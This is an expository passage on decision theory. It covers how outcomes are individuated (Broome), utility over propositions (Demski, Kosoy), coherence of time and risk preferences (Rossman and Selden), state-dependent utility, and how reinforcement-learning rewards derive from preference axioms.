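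To avoid this, Broome proposes that we distinguish two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Without such a difference, a rational agent must be indifferent between them. If it is reasonable to mind being a coward, Maurice can distinguish H_R from H_M, and his preferences are rational. If it isn't, staying home is a single outcome and his preferences are irrational.

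The rule is easy to apply in some cases. In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest would take a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but out of politeness would take the small apple over the large one. It is reasonable to care about being rude, so taking the large apple and leaving the small one is a different outcome from taking the large apple and leaving an orange. The commuter also passes, since having a job in San Francisco is a good reason to be there on weekdays. The taxi rider fails, because their only reason to be in Berkeley is that it's day 1, 4 or 7. The function for the twitching robot also fails, because one twitch more or less gives nobody a reason to prefer one history to another.

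Broome's rule means we have to judge which preferences are reasonable before we can check whether they are consistent. Broome accepts this and uses it to argue against "moderate Humeanism", the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. If we can redescribe outcomes without limit, every pattern of choices is coherent, so requiring coherence rules nothing out, which moderate Humeans can't accept. If we limit redescription by Broome's rule, some preferences are irrational whatever the agent's other preferences are, which contradicts moderate Humeanism.

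*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends moderate Humeanism against this argument. It argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a decision problem captures everything relevant to the agent, and can't determine whether that description is legitimate. On this view, staying home counts as two different alternatives for Maurice if the difference matters to him, and whether it should matter is a separate question.

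Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, also criticizes attempts to save the requirements of rationality by redescribing outcomes. People redescribe outcomes because some violations of transitivity look rational, which is a reason to doubt the requirement itself. If redescribing the outcomes can remove every such violation, we may have protected transitivity only by making it impossible to violate.

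Broome's rule seems too strict for defining a utility function, which should represent how an agent ranks futures even if its tastes are odd. If someone wants to be in Berkeley on day 4 for no further reason, a function that ignores this is not their utility function. But if the agent's own distinctions determine which outcomes count as different, we need evidence of those distinctions beyond its choices. Maurice could say that the two ways of staying home are different to him because he minds being a coward. He would make the same choices whether this were true or he said it only to escape the charge of inconsistency.

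### Whether an agent can rank complete futures

If futures are complete, the agent can care about any difference between them, but it also has to rank them. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) argues that this requirement is too strong. He criticises a view he calls "reductive utility". On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a rational agent's preferences are given by a function from worlds to numbers that a computer could calculate. Demski hadn't seen anyone set out the whole view in writing, but he thinks many people assume a good part of it.

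A physical description of the world lists particles or fields and doesn't mention apples, so an agent that wants an apple would need a utility function that can find apples among the particles. If the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, the function needs what Demski calls a beauty-detector or a consciousness-detector. Theories of physics also change. People wanted apples long before they knew about atoms. If their utility functions had applied to worlds as they then understood them, they would have had no way to evaluate the worlds they believed in after atoms were discovered.

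The other problem is calculating utility. A complete future may go on forever, so its description may be an infinite string of zeros and ones. A utility function is computable if there is a program that, given any margin of error, reads part of the string and stops with an answer within that margin. The program reads only finitely many digits before it stops, so the rest of the future can't change its answer.

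In Demski's example of a preference that fails this test, you get 10 if you ever push a button and −10 if you never do. We can write each future as a string, with a 0 for every day before you push it and a 1 for the day you do. Suppose a program could calculate the utility to within 1. Given a string of all zeros, it would have to stop at some point, say after a million digits, and give an answer close to −10. But it would give the same answer for a string with a million zeros followed by a 1, whose utility is 10. So no such program exists, although the preference is easy to state and doesn't seem unreasonable.

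This also limits the method for finding u_w, which compares each future with gambles between the best and the worst. If an agent could settle all these comparisons by calculation, we could use each answer to halve the range of possible values and compute a future's utility as precisely as we liked. With the button, nobody can do this, so no program can make all the comparisons that completeness requires.

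### Propositions instead of worlds

Demski thinks we can give up reductive utility and keep most of expected utility theory. His alternative comes from Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in whose theory an agent ranks propositions (Demski calls them events), such as "I get an orange" or "it rains tomorrow". We can combine propositions with "and", "or" and "not", but we don't have to think of them as sets of worlds. A world would be a proposition so specific that it settles everything, and the theory doesn't need any. Its axioms assume that every proposition can be divided into more specific ones.

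Each proposition X has a probability P(X) and a desirability V(X). If X and Y can't both be true, and at least one of them has a probability above 0, the desirability of "X or Y" is an average:

V(X or Y) = [P(X) · V(X) + P(Y) · V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Suppose that, after the week of apples, the agent gives "I get an apple" a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of 0.4, and gives "I get an orange" a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of 1. The desirability of getting one fruit or the other is

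(0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.22 / 0.4 = 0.55.

It is closer to the apple's desirability than to the orange's because the apple is more likely.

The formula works in the other direction too. Oranges can be sweet or sour. If a sweet orange has a desirability of 1.1 and a sour one 0.7, and three oranges in four are sweet, then "I get an orange" has a desirability of 0.75 × 1.1 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 1. We could keep dividing, for example into sweet oranges the agent eats alone and sweet oranges it shares, and never reach a complete future. The earlier formula for desirability under a condition started from the basic value V(h) of each whole history and averaged these values. Here there may be no whole histories to start from. The agent evaluates the propositions it can think about, and the only requirement is that its evaluations are consistent with each other.

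"Given a past" also changes its meaning. A past that settles everything up to the moment of choice would be a proposition about the past that nobody could make more specific, and there may be no such proposition. The agent can instead use a description C, such as "I have eaten apples all week", and rank futures by the desirability of "C and X" for different propositions X. Two apple-eating weeks with different weather then count as the same past, unless the agent thinks of the weather.

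The numbers in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory are less definite than u_w. Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities in each lottery as given, but Jeffrey and Bolker have to derive both the probabilities P and the desirabilities V from the same ranking of propositions. In general, more than one pair of P and V represents that ranking, and two such pairs can assign different probabilities to the same proposition.

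Demski returns to the button example to show that the agent no longer has to evaluate an infinite future. It needs only a probability that it will ever push the button, which it revises each day. For example, it might start with a probability of 1/2 that it never pushes the button, 1/4 that it pushes it on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. Its expected utility is then 0. After one day without a push, the probability that it will ever push the button falls to 1/3, and its expected utility to about −3.3. After two days, they are 1/5 and −6. Each figure is easy to calculate, even though no program can calculate the utility of every complete future. Demski adds that an agent like this would push the button at once, and that he isn't offering a solution to the logical puzzle the example comes from.

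### Kosoy's reply

In her review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, agrees that an agent shouldn't need to know physics before it can want anything. But she thinks Jeffrey and Bolker's theory offers only a hint of a solution, since it doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how the agent should revise their desirabilities as it learns. She also thinks we can keep utility functions, because an agent can have one over worlds described in its own terms, with people and apples in them. When it later learns about atoms, it gets a more detailed model of how people and apples behave, but its values stay the same. Kosoy's own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, develops a version of this idea with a utility function, though she says it has its own problems and needs a different notion of expected value.

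She also doubts that anybody needs a utility function that no program can calculate, and she has a counterexample to the claim that propositions make such functions manageable. Suppose someone runs a randomly chosen computer program, and the button goes down on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. We can calculate the probability that the button goes down by any given day by running programs for that many steps. But the probability that it ever goes down is the probability that a random program eventually stops, which is called Chaitin's constant, and no program can calculate it to arbitrary precision. So no program can calculate the desirability of the situation to arbitrary precision either, and Demski's arithmetic was easy because he chose probabilities that are easy to calculate.

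Kosoy's other objection is that an agent with preferences like these may have no best plan. Suppose pushing the button on day n has utility 10 − 1/n, and never pushing it still has utility −10. Whatever day you choose, the next day would be slightly better, but if you always wait for the next day, you get the worst result. Demski had already pointed out that an agent with some reason to delay could put off pushing the button forever while still believing that it will push it. In reply to Kosoy, he suggested that such an agent should aim to limit its losses rather than look for the best plan. He wants a theory that covers as many coherent preferences as possible, so that it doesn't exclude any that people have, but he says he hasn't yet done anything to confirm that this helps.

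Kosoy seems to have the stronger argument about calculation. Her example shows that replacing worlds with propositions doesn't by itself make an agent's evaluations computable, and it's hard to think of an ordinary human preference that depends on whether something ever happens in an infinite future. She and Demski are closer than they seem on how to describe the world, since neither wants utility to depend on particles. They still disagree about whether an agent's picture of the world is ever finished. Demski thinks we can always add another fact to a world we have imagined, so there is no final set of worlds for a utility function to apply to. Kosoy thinks a list of the things the agent cares about, described in its own terms, is enough.

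Kosoy's approach suits the fruit example, since the agent can rank an orange, an apple and nothing without describing the rest of the universe. But the utility of a coarse outcome depends partly on the agent's beliefs. "An orange" covers sweet and sour oranges, and its utility of 1 depends on three in four being sweet. If the shop changes its supplier and half the oranges are sour, the utility of an orange falls to 0.9, although the agent likes each kind as much as before.

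## Why separate utility functions for each past do not make one utility function

In the fruit example, u_A gives the orange 1, the apple 0.4 and nothing 0, while u_O gives the apple 1, the orange 0.7 and nothing 0. These two lists do not make one utility function on whole histories, because the zero and the unit of each list are arbitrary. If we combine them by setting U(A, orange) = 1, U(O, orange) = 0.7 and so on, comparisons between histories with different pasts can depend on which zeros and units we picked.

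Consider two lotteries over whole histories:

- Lottery 1 gives (A, orange) or (O, nothing), each with probability 0.5.
- Lottery 2 gives (A, nothing) or (O, apple), each with probability 0.5.

Both lotteries have an expected value of 0.5 on the combined list. If we double every number in u_O, the agent's preferences after the week of oranges stay the same, but lottery 2's expected value rises to 1 while lottery 1's stays at 0.5. If we double u_A instead, the two values are reversed. So the tie is no evidence that the agent is indifferent between the lotteries.

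The zero point of each utility function also matters, though not for comparing these two lotteries. Adding 1 to every number in u_A raises both lotteries' scores by 0.5, because both give A the same probability. But it also raises (A, apple) from 0.4 to 1.4, which moves it above (O, orange) at 0.7.

Any whole-history utility that fits the agent's preferences after both weeks has the form

U(A, f) = a_A · u_A(f) + b_A and U(O, f) = a_O · u_O(f) + b_O,

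with a_A and a_O above 0. We can set a_A = 1 and b_A = 0, because U needs some zero and unit of its own. That leaves a_O and b_O, which depend on how the agent compares histories with different pasts. With n pasts, there are 2(n − 1) such numbers to find, and the rankings ≽_w don't help with any of them.

### Comparisons across pasts can conflict

Suppose the agent can compare some whole histories with different pasts. It enjoys oranges enough to be indifferent between (O, nothing) and (A, apple), and it is indifferent between (O, apple) and (A, orange). The first comparison gives b_O = 0.4, and the second gives a_O + b_O = 1, so a_O = 0.6. Then U(O, orange) = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.82. Lottery 1 now has an expected utility of 0.7 and lottery 2 has 0.5, so the agent should prefer lottery 1.

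Two comparisons were enough to find both numbers, so a third might not fit them. Suppose the agent could also get a pear after the week of apples, with u_A(pear) = 0.9, and is indifferent between (A, pear) and (O, orange). Then U(O, orange) would have to be 0.9, but we just calculated it as 0.82. No single utility function fits this agent, even though its preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms after each week and its ranking of the sure histories is consistent.

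The conflict comes from the agent's attitudes to risk. After the week of apples, the agent finds a pear as good as a gamble with a 5/6 chance of an orange and a 1/6 chance of an apple. We can replace each of these outcomes with the history after O that the agent finds equally good. The pear becomes an orange, and the gamble becomes a 5/6 chance of an apple and a 1/6 chance of nothing. But after the week of oranges, the agent prefers the gamble, which has a utility of 0.83, to the orange, which has a utility of 0.7.

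### Coherence

Economists face the same problem when they study saving. In Rossman and Selden (1978), in *Time Preferences, Conditional Risk Preferences, and Two-Period Cardinal Utility*, the past is the amount c1 that someone consumes in a first period, and the future is the amount c2 that they consume in a second. The person knows c1 but may face a lottery over c2. Rossman and Selden start from two kinds of preference:

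- Time preferences rank pairs of sure amounts. An ordinal utility function U(c1, c2) represents them.
- Conditional risk preferences rank lotteries over c2 for a fixed c1. For each c1, they have their own von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function V_c1.

We could write the separate utility functions as one function of both amounts, V(c1, c2) = V_c1(c2). Rossman and Selden warn against reading it as a utility function for the two periods, because its expected value is meaningful only when we compare options with the same c1.

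*A New Representation of Preferences over "Certain x Uncertain" Consumption Pairs* (Selden, 1978) gives the formula V_c1(c2) = log(c2 − b·c1), where c1 and c2 are consumption in the first and second periods and b is above 0. This could describe someone who gets used to a standard of living and becomes more careful about falling below it. If b is 0.5, consuming 10 and then 20 scores log 15, while consuming 20 and then 20 scores only log 10. These scores don't imply that the person would rather consume less in the first period, because the formula describes only how they rank second-period lotteries once c1 is fixed. That would follow only if the formula were a two-period utility function.

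Rossman and Selden connect the different pasts with a transfer mapping, which converts a lottery over second-period amounts following a first-period amount x into a lottery following another first-period amount x′. The mapping replaces each possible result y with the amount y′ that makes (x′, y′) exactly as good as (x, y), and keeps the probabilities the same. If x′ is larger than x, each y′ is smaller than the y it replaces, because consuming more now makes up for consuming less later. We did the same with the fruit when we replaced the pear with an orange.

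Conditional risk preferences are coherent if the mapping preserves indifference, meaning that whenever the person is indifferent between two lotteries after x, they are also indifferent between the transferred lotteries after x′. Some results may have no equally good counterpart after x′, and the mapping does not apply to them.

Rossman and Selden prove that coherence is necessary and sufficient for a two-period utility function W(c1, c2) whose expected value ranks all the options, given their other assumptions:

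- The person has a complete and transitive ranking of all pairs of a sure c1 and a lottery over c2.
- For each c1, expected utility represents their ranking of the lotteries.
- Their time preferences are continuous, and they prefer more consumption to less in either period.
- Their ranking of sure pairs agrees with their ranking of all the options.

Coherence is necessary for W to exist. If W exists, it gives (x, y) and (x′, y′) the same number whenever they are equally good. Replacing each result of a lottery with an equally good one therefore doesn't change the lottery's expected utility, so two lotteries that were equally good before the transfer are equally good after it.

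Rossman and Selden prove sufficiency by carrying the utility function for one value of c1 over to other values with the transfer mapping. Some pairs have no counterpart after the original c1, so a single step may not reach every pair. They therefore use a chain of overlapping regions and rescale the utilities in each new region to agree with the previous ones in the overlap.

If W exists, we can therefore calculate it from the time preferences and the risk preferences after just one first-period amount, x. To find W(c1, c2), we find the amount y that makes (x, y) as good as (c1, c2), and set W(c1, c2) = V_x(y). This works for every pair that has such a y. Rossman and Selden credit the procedure to Jack Hirshleifer, and to Jacques Drèze and Franco Modigliani before him. Since W also determines the risk preferences after other first-period amounts, we can't choose those freely.

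### An agent whose caution disappears

In one of Rossman and Selden's examples, this has a very strange result. The time preferences are

U(c1, c2) = (1/c1² + 1/c2²)^(−1/2).

Someone with these preferences likes to keep consumption fairly even across the two periods, since a large amount in one does little to make up for a small amount in the other. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a person substitutes consumption in one period for consumption in the other, is 1/3 here.

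After a first-period consumption of 10,000, the person's utility for second-period consumption is −1/c2. Relative risk aversion, a standard measure of caution, is −c2 · V″(c2)/V′(c2), where V′ and V″ are the first and second derivatives of the utility function V. It is positive for people who avoid risk, 0 for people who are neutral about it and negative for people who seek it. For −1/c2 it is always 2, an ordinary degree of caution.

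To find W, we need the y that makes (10,000, y) as good as (c1, c2). Since U must be the same for both,

1/y² = 1/c1² + 1/c2² − 1/10,000².

If we call the right-hand side q, then W(c1, c2) = −1/y = −√q. Differentiating with respect to c2 gives

W′ = 1/(c2³ · q^(1/2)) and W″ = −3/(c2⁴ · q^(1/2)) + 1/(c2⁶ · q^(3/2)),

so relative risk aversion is

−c2 · W″/W′ = 3 − 1/(c2² · q).

If c1 is 10,000, q is 1/c2² and the formula gives 3 − 1 = 2, as it should. Suppose c1 rises to 11,000 while c2 stays at 22,400. In units of 10⁻⁹, 1/c1² is 8.26446, 1/c2² is 1.99298 and 1/10,000² is 10, so q is 8.26446 + 1.99298 − 10 = 0.25744. Dividing 1.99298 by 0.25744 gives 7.74, so relative risk aversion is 3 − 7.74 = −4.74. Rossman and Selden print −4.76, probably because of rounding. A 10% rise in first-period consumption has therefore changed the person from risk-averse to strongly risk-seeking.

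The transfer mapping shows how this happens. The amounts in each row make the two pairs equally good:

| c2 if c1 is 11,000 | c2 if c1 is 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 21,400 | about 47,200 |
| 22,400 | about 62,300 |
| 23,400 | about 105,000 |

Someone who has consumed 11,000 chooses between a sure 22,400 and a coin toss that gives 21,400 or 23,400. The matching choice after consuming 10,000 is between a sure 62,300 and a toss that gives 47,200 or 105,000. Even a cautious person might take that second toss, because it offers a gain of 42,700 against a loss of 15,100. With the utility function −1/c2, it is worth about as much as a sure 65,200, so they take it. If a single function W represents their preferences, they must also take the toss after 11,000. They would want a sure 22,524 to give it up, whereas after 10,000 they would have given up the same toss for a sure 22,355.

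We can insist on a two-period utility function and accept that the person becomes risk-seeking after 11,000, or we can suppose that they remain cautious, with a relative risk aversion of 2 after every first-period amount. If they remain cautious, their risk preferences aren't coherent, and no two-period utility function represents them. This second description seems much closer to how people behave, and nothing in the person's preferences after any one past looks odd.

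*On the Recoverability of Risk and Time Preferences from Consumption and Asset Demands* (Polemarchakis and Selden, 1984) considers people with a constant elasticity of substitution and the same constant relative risk aversion after every past. Their preferences are coherent only if relative risk aversion equals 1 divided by the elasticity, so an elasticity of 1/3 requires a relative risk aversion of 3.

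Time preferences and the risk preferences after just one past can be enough to rule out a two-period utility function. Suppose the person has the same time preferences as before, but their utility for c2 after consuming 10,000 is log c2. Under these time preferences, they prefer (11,000, 25,000) to (10,000, c2) however large c2 is. So W(11,000, 25,000) would have to be greater than log c2 for every c2, which is impossible because log c2 grows without limit. Rossman and Selden give a general version of this example.

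### Certainty equivalents instead of a common scale

Selden's paper offers a way to rank all the options without coherence. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good. For a lottery F over second-period consumption, it is

ĉ2(c1, F) = V_c1⁻¹(E[V_c1(c2)]),

where E is the expected value under F, and V_c1⁻¹ turns a utility back into an amount. Selden ranks options in two steps:

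1. Replace each lottery with its certainty equivalent, using the risk preferences that go with its c1.
2. Compare the resulting pairs of sure amounts, using the time preferences U.

Rescaling is no longer a problem. If we double V_11,000, the expected utility and the utility of every sure amount both double, so the certainty equivalent stays the same. Selden notes that we can replace each V_c1 with its own positive affine transformation, and U with any function that keeps the sure pairs in the same order. We don't need a common scale for different pasts, because we compare amounts of consumption and not utilities.

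The method needs a sure future exactly as good as each lottery. Amounts of money provide one, but the fruit doesn't. After the week of apples, an even chance of an orange or nothing has a utility of 0.5, and none of the sure futures has that utility. The method also needs a ranking of sure histories with different pasts, which the agent's preferences after each past don't provide.

Selden thinks his approach is more sensible than assuming a two-period utility function, because it describes attitudes to time and to risk separately. Suppose we want to know how much someone will save if the return on their savings is uncertain. They may dislike uneven consumption over time, and they may dislike risk. Selden gives each attitude its own parameter, so he can study what happens when only one of them changes. In the standard theory, the two parameters have to be equal. This follows from requiring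 the utility of a lottery to be an average of the utilities of its results, and isn't meant to reflect a fact about savers.

But there is a price for giving up coherence. Take the person from the last example, and suppose that they are equally cautious after every past. They can choose between two plans, and the same coin settles both:

- Consume 11,000 now, then 21,400 on heads or 23,400 on tails.
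- Consume 10,000 now, then about 47,200 on heads or about 105,000 on tails.

Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the person finds the two histories equally good. Selden's method still ranks the second plan higher. The first has a certainty equivalent of 22,355, which makes it as good as consuming 10,000 and then about 61,400. The second is as good as consuming 10,000 and then about 65,200. So the person strictly prefers the second plan, although they know that they won't mind which plan they chose once the coin has landed.

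This seems hard to defend if the person cares only about which whole history they end up with. They might reply that they live through the first period without knowing how the coin will land, while the comparison of sure histories leaves out that uncertainty. Rossman and Selden say coherence has some intuitive appeal but don't claim that rationality requires it.

Whether real people are coherent is partly an empirical question. Polemarchakis and Selden show that, under some conditions, we can work out a person's time and risk preferences from how much they consume and which assets they buy at different prices. We could then check in principle whether those preferences are coherent. If the person can buy a safe asset and a risky one, we need to know only the mean and variance of the risky asset's returns. If they can buy only one risky asset, the same observations generally fit more than one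 set of preferences.

Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019), in *Incomplete Market Demand Tests for Kreps-Porteus-Selden Preferences*, note that economists have widely used Selden's method to analyse saving and asset prices, and that it is equivalent to the two-period version of a theory by Kreps and Porteus. They add that with more than two periods, time and risk preferences can't generally be separated completely.

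### Assuming preferences over lotteries that mix pasts

A much quicker way to get a single utility function is to assume that the agent ranks all lotteries over whole histories, including lotteries 1 and 2, and that this ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The theorem then gives a utility function U over whole histories. If we fix the past at w, U also represents the agent's ranking of lotteries over futures after w, so it is one of the permissible versions of u_w. The ranking of whole-history lotteries also determines the relative units and zeros of the utility functions for different pasts.

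Rossman and Selden object to this shortcut. In their setting, first-period consumption is always certain, so the person never faces a lottery over different amounts of it. The person may have no preferences about such lotteries, or may have preferences that violate the axioms, even though a two-period utility function represents their preferences among the options they do face. Assuming the extra preferences also doesn't help us check whether given time and risk preferences fit together, which is the purpose of coherence.

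This problem is more serious for some pasts than for others. On Monday, the fruit-eater could learn that a coin toss will decide whether it gets a week of apples (A) or a week of oranges (O). It could then choose a plan for Sunday, either an orange after A and nothing after O, or nothing after A and an apple after O. These plans are lotteries 1 and 2, and choosing between them is an ordinary choice. If the fruit-eater could also choose its week, we could find the zeros as well as the units.

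Other pasts are harder to put in a lottery. Someone who grew up by the sea may have firm views about where to retire, but no view about whether a childhood by the sea and a retirement in the city would be better than a childhood in the mountains and a retirement by a lake. If we pressed them for an answer, we might create a preference rather than find one they already had.

Even in the fruit case, the agent's choice on Monday reflects its ranking of histories on Monday, while ≽_w is its ranking at the end of w. If the two rankings differ, as they can with Parfit's drug, no single utility function over whole histories can represent both, whatever units and zeros we choose.

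### Separating beliefs from utility scales

We might hope to find the relative units from choices that the agent makes after the week is over. It would have to be unsure which week it had. Suppose it wakes up on Sunday with no memory of the week, although its tastes still depend on what it ate. It can have one of two tickets:

- Ticket 1 gives an orange if the week was A and nothing if it was O.
- Ticket 2 gives nothing if the week was A and an apple if it was O.

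If the agent is indifferent, it might think that A and O are equally likely and use the same unit for u_A and u_O. Or it might think that O is twice as likely as A and use a unit for u_A that is twice as large. Both explanations also fit its choices among all other tickets of this kind, because we can always multiply the utilities for one past by a positive number, divide its probability by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

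Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. A "state" is a way the world might be, such as rain or sunshine, and an agent's utility for a prize may depend on the state in which it receives it. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane discussed the problem in 1990. Edi Karni has discussed it too, and according to Baccelli's *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), he has been trying since 1996 to get other decision theorists to notice it.

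Baccelli illustrates the problem with a case that goes back to letters between Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He is a surgeon, and we want to know what he thinks of her chances, so we ask him to bet. He thinks success and failure are equally likely, but if she dies, he will enjoy everything half as much. He therefore values a bet that pays $100 if she lives as much as one that pays $200 if she dies. If we assume a dollar is worth the same to him either way, we conclude he gives the operation a 2/3 chance of success.

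If her death would make him completely indifferent to money, he would pay nothing for a bet that pays out when the operation fails, and we might conclude that he is certain of success. In both versions, his choices satisfy all the axioms of Savage's 1954 theorem, which is supposed to derive an agent's beliefs and utilities from its choices.

Savage replied that we should describe the outcomes more fully, for example as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Baccelli objects that Savage's theory would then require the agent to consider impossible options, such as one that gives "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. The fruit-eater would likewise have to consider getting (A, orange) after a week of oranges.

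*An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) proposes a solution that uses two rankings. The first is over ordinary acts, which, like the tickets, give the agent a lottery over prizes in each state. This ranking determines only the product of probability and utility for each state, up to a constant that can differ between states. The second is over lotteries with stated probabilities whose results are pairs of a prize and a state, much like lotteries over whole histories. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem turns this second ranking into a utility function with the same zero and unit for all states.

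Under a consistency axiom, if two options differ only in what happens in one state, the agent must order them the same way in both rankings, unless it gives that state a probability of 0. Karni and Schmeidler can then divide the products from the first ranking by the utilities from the second to get the probabilities. The probabilities are unique as long as, in every state, the agent prefers some prize to another.

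Karni and Schmeidler admit that some of the comparisons are hard to imagine, such as a football fan comparing watching a match in the stadium in the rain with watching it on television while the sun shines outside. Nobody faces that choice, because the weather is the same wherever the fan watches. They defend the assumption by arguing that people sometimes change the probabilities of states. Someone who cancels a flight in bad weather and travels by land changes how long they are likely to live, and so reveals a preference between lotteries with different probabilities for the same states.

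That defence works less well for pasts. The fruit-eater can influence which week it has, but once w is over, nothing it does can change the probability that w happened.

Later work has tried to assume less. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler and colleagues, 1983) requires the agent's actual preferences to be consistent with its preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. But *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that this distribution is arbitrary, so the method doesn't guarantee unique probabilities, whereas a developed version of Karni and Schmeidler's earlier method does.

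*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) likewise requires the decision maker to rank hypothetical distributions, in this case over what would happen under each available decision. This makes the utility function unique up to a positive affine transformation. In an alternative version, where the state is the type of individual that the decision affects, observing all the decision maker's preferences still leaves a separate additive constant undetermined for each type. These constants are like the zeros b_w, which also make no difference when every option gives each past the same probability.

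Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices. To rank lotteries over prizes and states, Mr. Smith has to set aside what he believes about the operation and accept the probabilities we give him. If two lotteries give different probabilities of success, he has to compare them as if each probability were correct. The fruit-eater has to set aside even more. After a week of apples, it knows what it ate, but to rank lotteries 1 and 2 it has to treat its own past as the result of a coin toss.

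## Preferences that ignore the past, and the reward functions they yield

If the agent can rank lotteries in which a coin toss determines its own past, and this ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a single utility function covers every whole history. The function can still be hard to use, because the axioms let each history have its own utility. Two histories that differ only in what the agent ate one morning could have very different utilities, and the agent would then have to remember that meal to use the function.

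In reinforcement learning, which studies how agents learn good behaviour from feedback, researchers usually build utility from rewards, which are numbers the agent receives after each step. The agent aims for the highest expected total. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising a total of this kind. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions an agent's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

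### A reward for every history

Let h be the history so far and t the next transition, a single step in which the agent acts and the world responds. We write h·t for h followed by t. Let u be a utility function on finite histories, with u(ε) = 0 for the empty history ε.

Bowling and colleagues point out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are already enough to define a reward:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

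The reward for a step is the resulting change in utility. If the utility of a history starts at 0 and is 3 after one step, 1 after two and 6 after three, the rewards are 3, −2 and 5, which add up to 6. The rewards for any history add up to its utility in the same way, because the intermediate utilities cancel.

But the reward for a step depends on everything that came before it. If ten things can happen at each step, there are 10^30 possible histories after thirty steps, and the same transition could have a different reward after each of them. With limited memory, neither the agent nor an observer who wants to supply the reward can work it out. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, would be much more useful, but it doesn't exist for every ranking.

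### Memorylessness

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derived single-step rewards from axioms about preferences. He assumed that the agent's ranking of what could happen from a state doesn't depend on the time or on how the agent got there. He also added three axioms to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four, including a version of dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to keep preferring the plan it preferred at the start. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) reached essentially the same formula by adding only one axiom to the four.

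They consider a world with states, where the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of what happens next. Their axiom, memorylessness, applies to any history h that ends in a state s, and any lotteries L and M over continuations from s:

h·L ≽ h·M exactly when L ≽ M.

Putting the same past in front of two lotteries never changes how the agent ranks them. So if two pasts end in the same state, the agent ranks the lotteries over what follows the same way after both.

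The formula follows from the uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Take a transition t that ends in s. The numbers u(τ) represent the agent's ranking of lotteries over continuations τ from s. By memorylessness, the numbers u(t·τ) represent the same ranking. Two functions that represent the same ranking by their expected values can differ only by a positive affine transformation, so there are numbers r(t) and m(t), with m(t) above 0, such that

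u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) · u(τ)

for every continuation τ. If τ is empty, this becomes u(t) = r(t), so r(t) is the utility of the step on its own. The reward multiplier m(t) scales the utility of everything that comes after it.

Suppose that r(t) = 2 and m(t) = 0.5, and that two continuations are worth 10 and 4. After t, they are worth 2 + 5 = 7 and 2 + 2 = 4. After another transition into the same state, with a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 2, they are worth 21 and 9. Multiplying 7 and 4 by 4 and then subtracting 7 from each gives 21 and 9.

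With only two continuations, a transformation like this exists whenever the order is the same, so a stricter test needs a third. Suppose the third is worth 8, which makes it as good as a 2/3 chance of the best continuation and a 1/3 chance of the worst. It is then worth 6 after the first transition and 17 after the second, two-thirds of the way from worst to best in both cases. An agent that was more cautious after one transition than after the other would violate memorylessness, even if it always ranked the three sure continuations in the same order.

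Without memorylessness, each past w needs its own function u_w, along with a unit a_w and a zero b_w that connect it to the others. Memorylessness lets all pasts that end in the same state share one function. The zero b_w is the utility of w, and the unit a_w is the product of the multipliers of the steps in w. We therefore need two numbers for each transition instead of one for each history.

The agent can also forget its past when it acts. After a history h, it maximises u(h) plus a positive multiple of the expected utility of what follows. It can't change u(h) or the multiple, so its best choice depends only on the current state.

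The multipliers matter before the step, when the agent may still be able to choose or bet on it. Mr. Smith, the surgeon in the betting example, would enjoy everything half as much if his wife died, so if her recovery has a multiplier of 1, her death has a multiplier of 0.5. The multiplier affects how he values bets on the operation, but not his choices once the operation is over.

Some of the comparisons behind the theorem are hard to make sense of. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh let lotteries mix histories that start from different states, and they treat the empty history as the same outcome wherever it occurs, as if stopping in one state were as good as stopping in another. Pitis admits that an agent only chooses between futures that start from the same state. He imagines it choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", before it knows where it will start, and adds that someone who designs an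 artificial agent faces a similar choice. This may be reasonable for a designer, but for anyone else the earlier problem with lotteries that mix pasts remains.

### Multipliers that vary from step to step

A Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning, has one multiplier for all steps, the discount factor γ. It is below 1, so later rewards count for less. Pitis shows that using a single multiplier is too restrictive. He imagines an agent that walks forever along the side of a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down from one path to the next but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path forever has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100.

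To see the problem, suppose that the best plan, which is to get down to the low path at once, is worth 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle one. Suppose also that waiting one step before starting it costs 10 on either path. Let r be the reward for one step along the high path. Waiting one step there is worth r + 70γ, which has to equal 60. If γ is 0.9, r is −3, and an agent that stays on the high path forever gets

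−3 / (1 − 0.9) = −30.

By the same calculation, a step along the middle path has a reward of −2, and staying there forever is worth −20. Pitis gives the same figures for a discount factor of 0.9. Both figures are wrong, and using them puts the middle path above the high one. Changing the discount factor doesn't correct this ranking, because the middle path's value is always 10 higher than the high path's.

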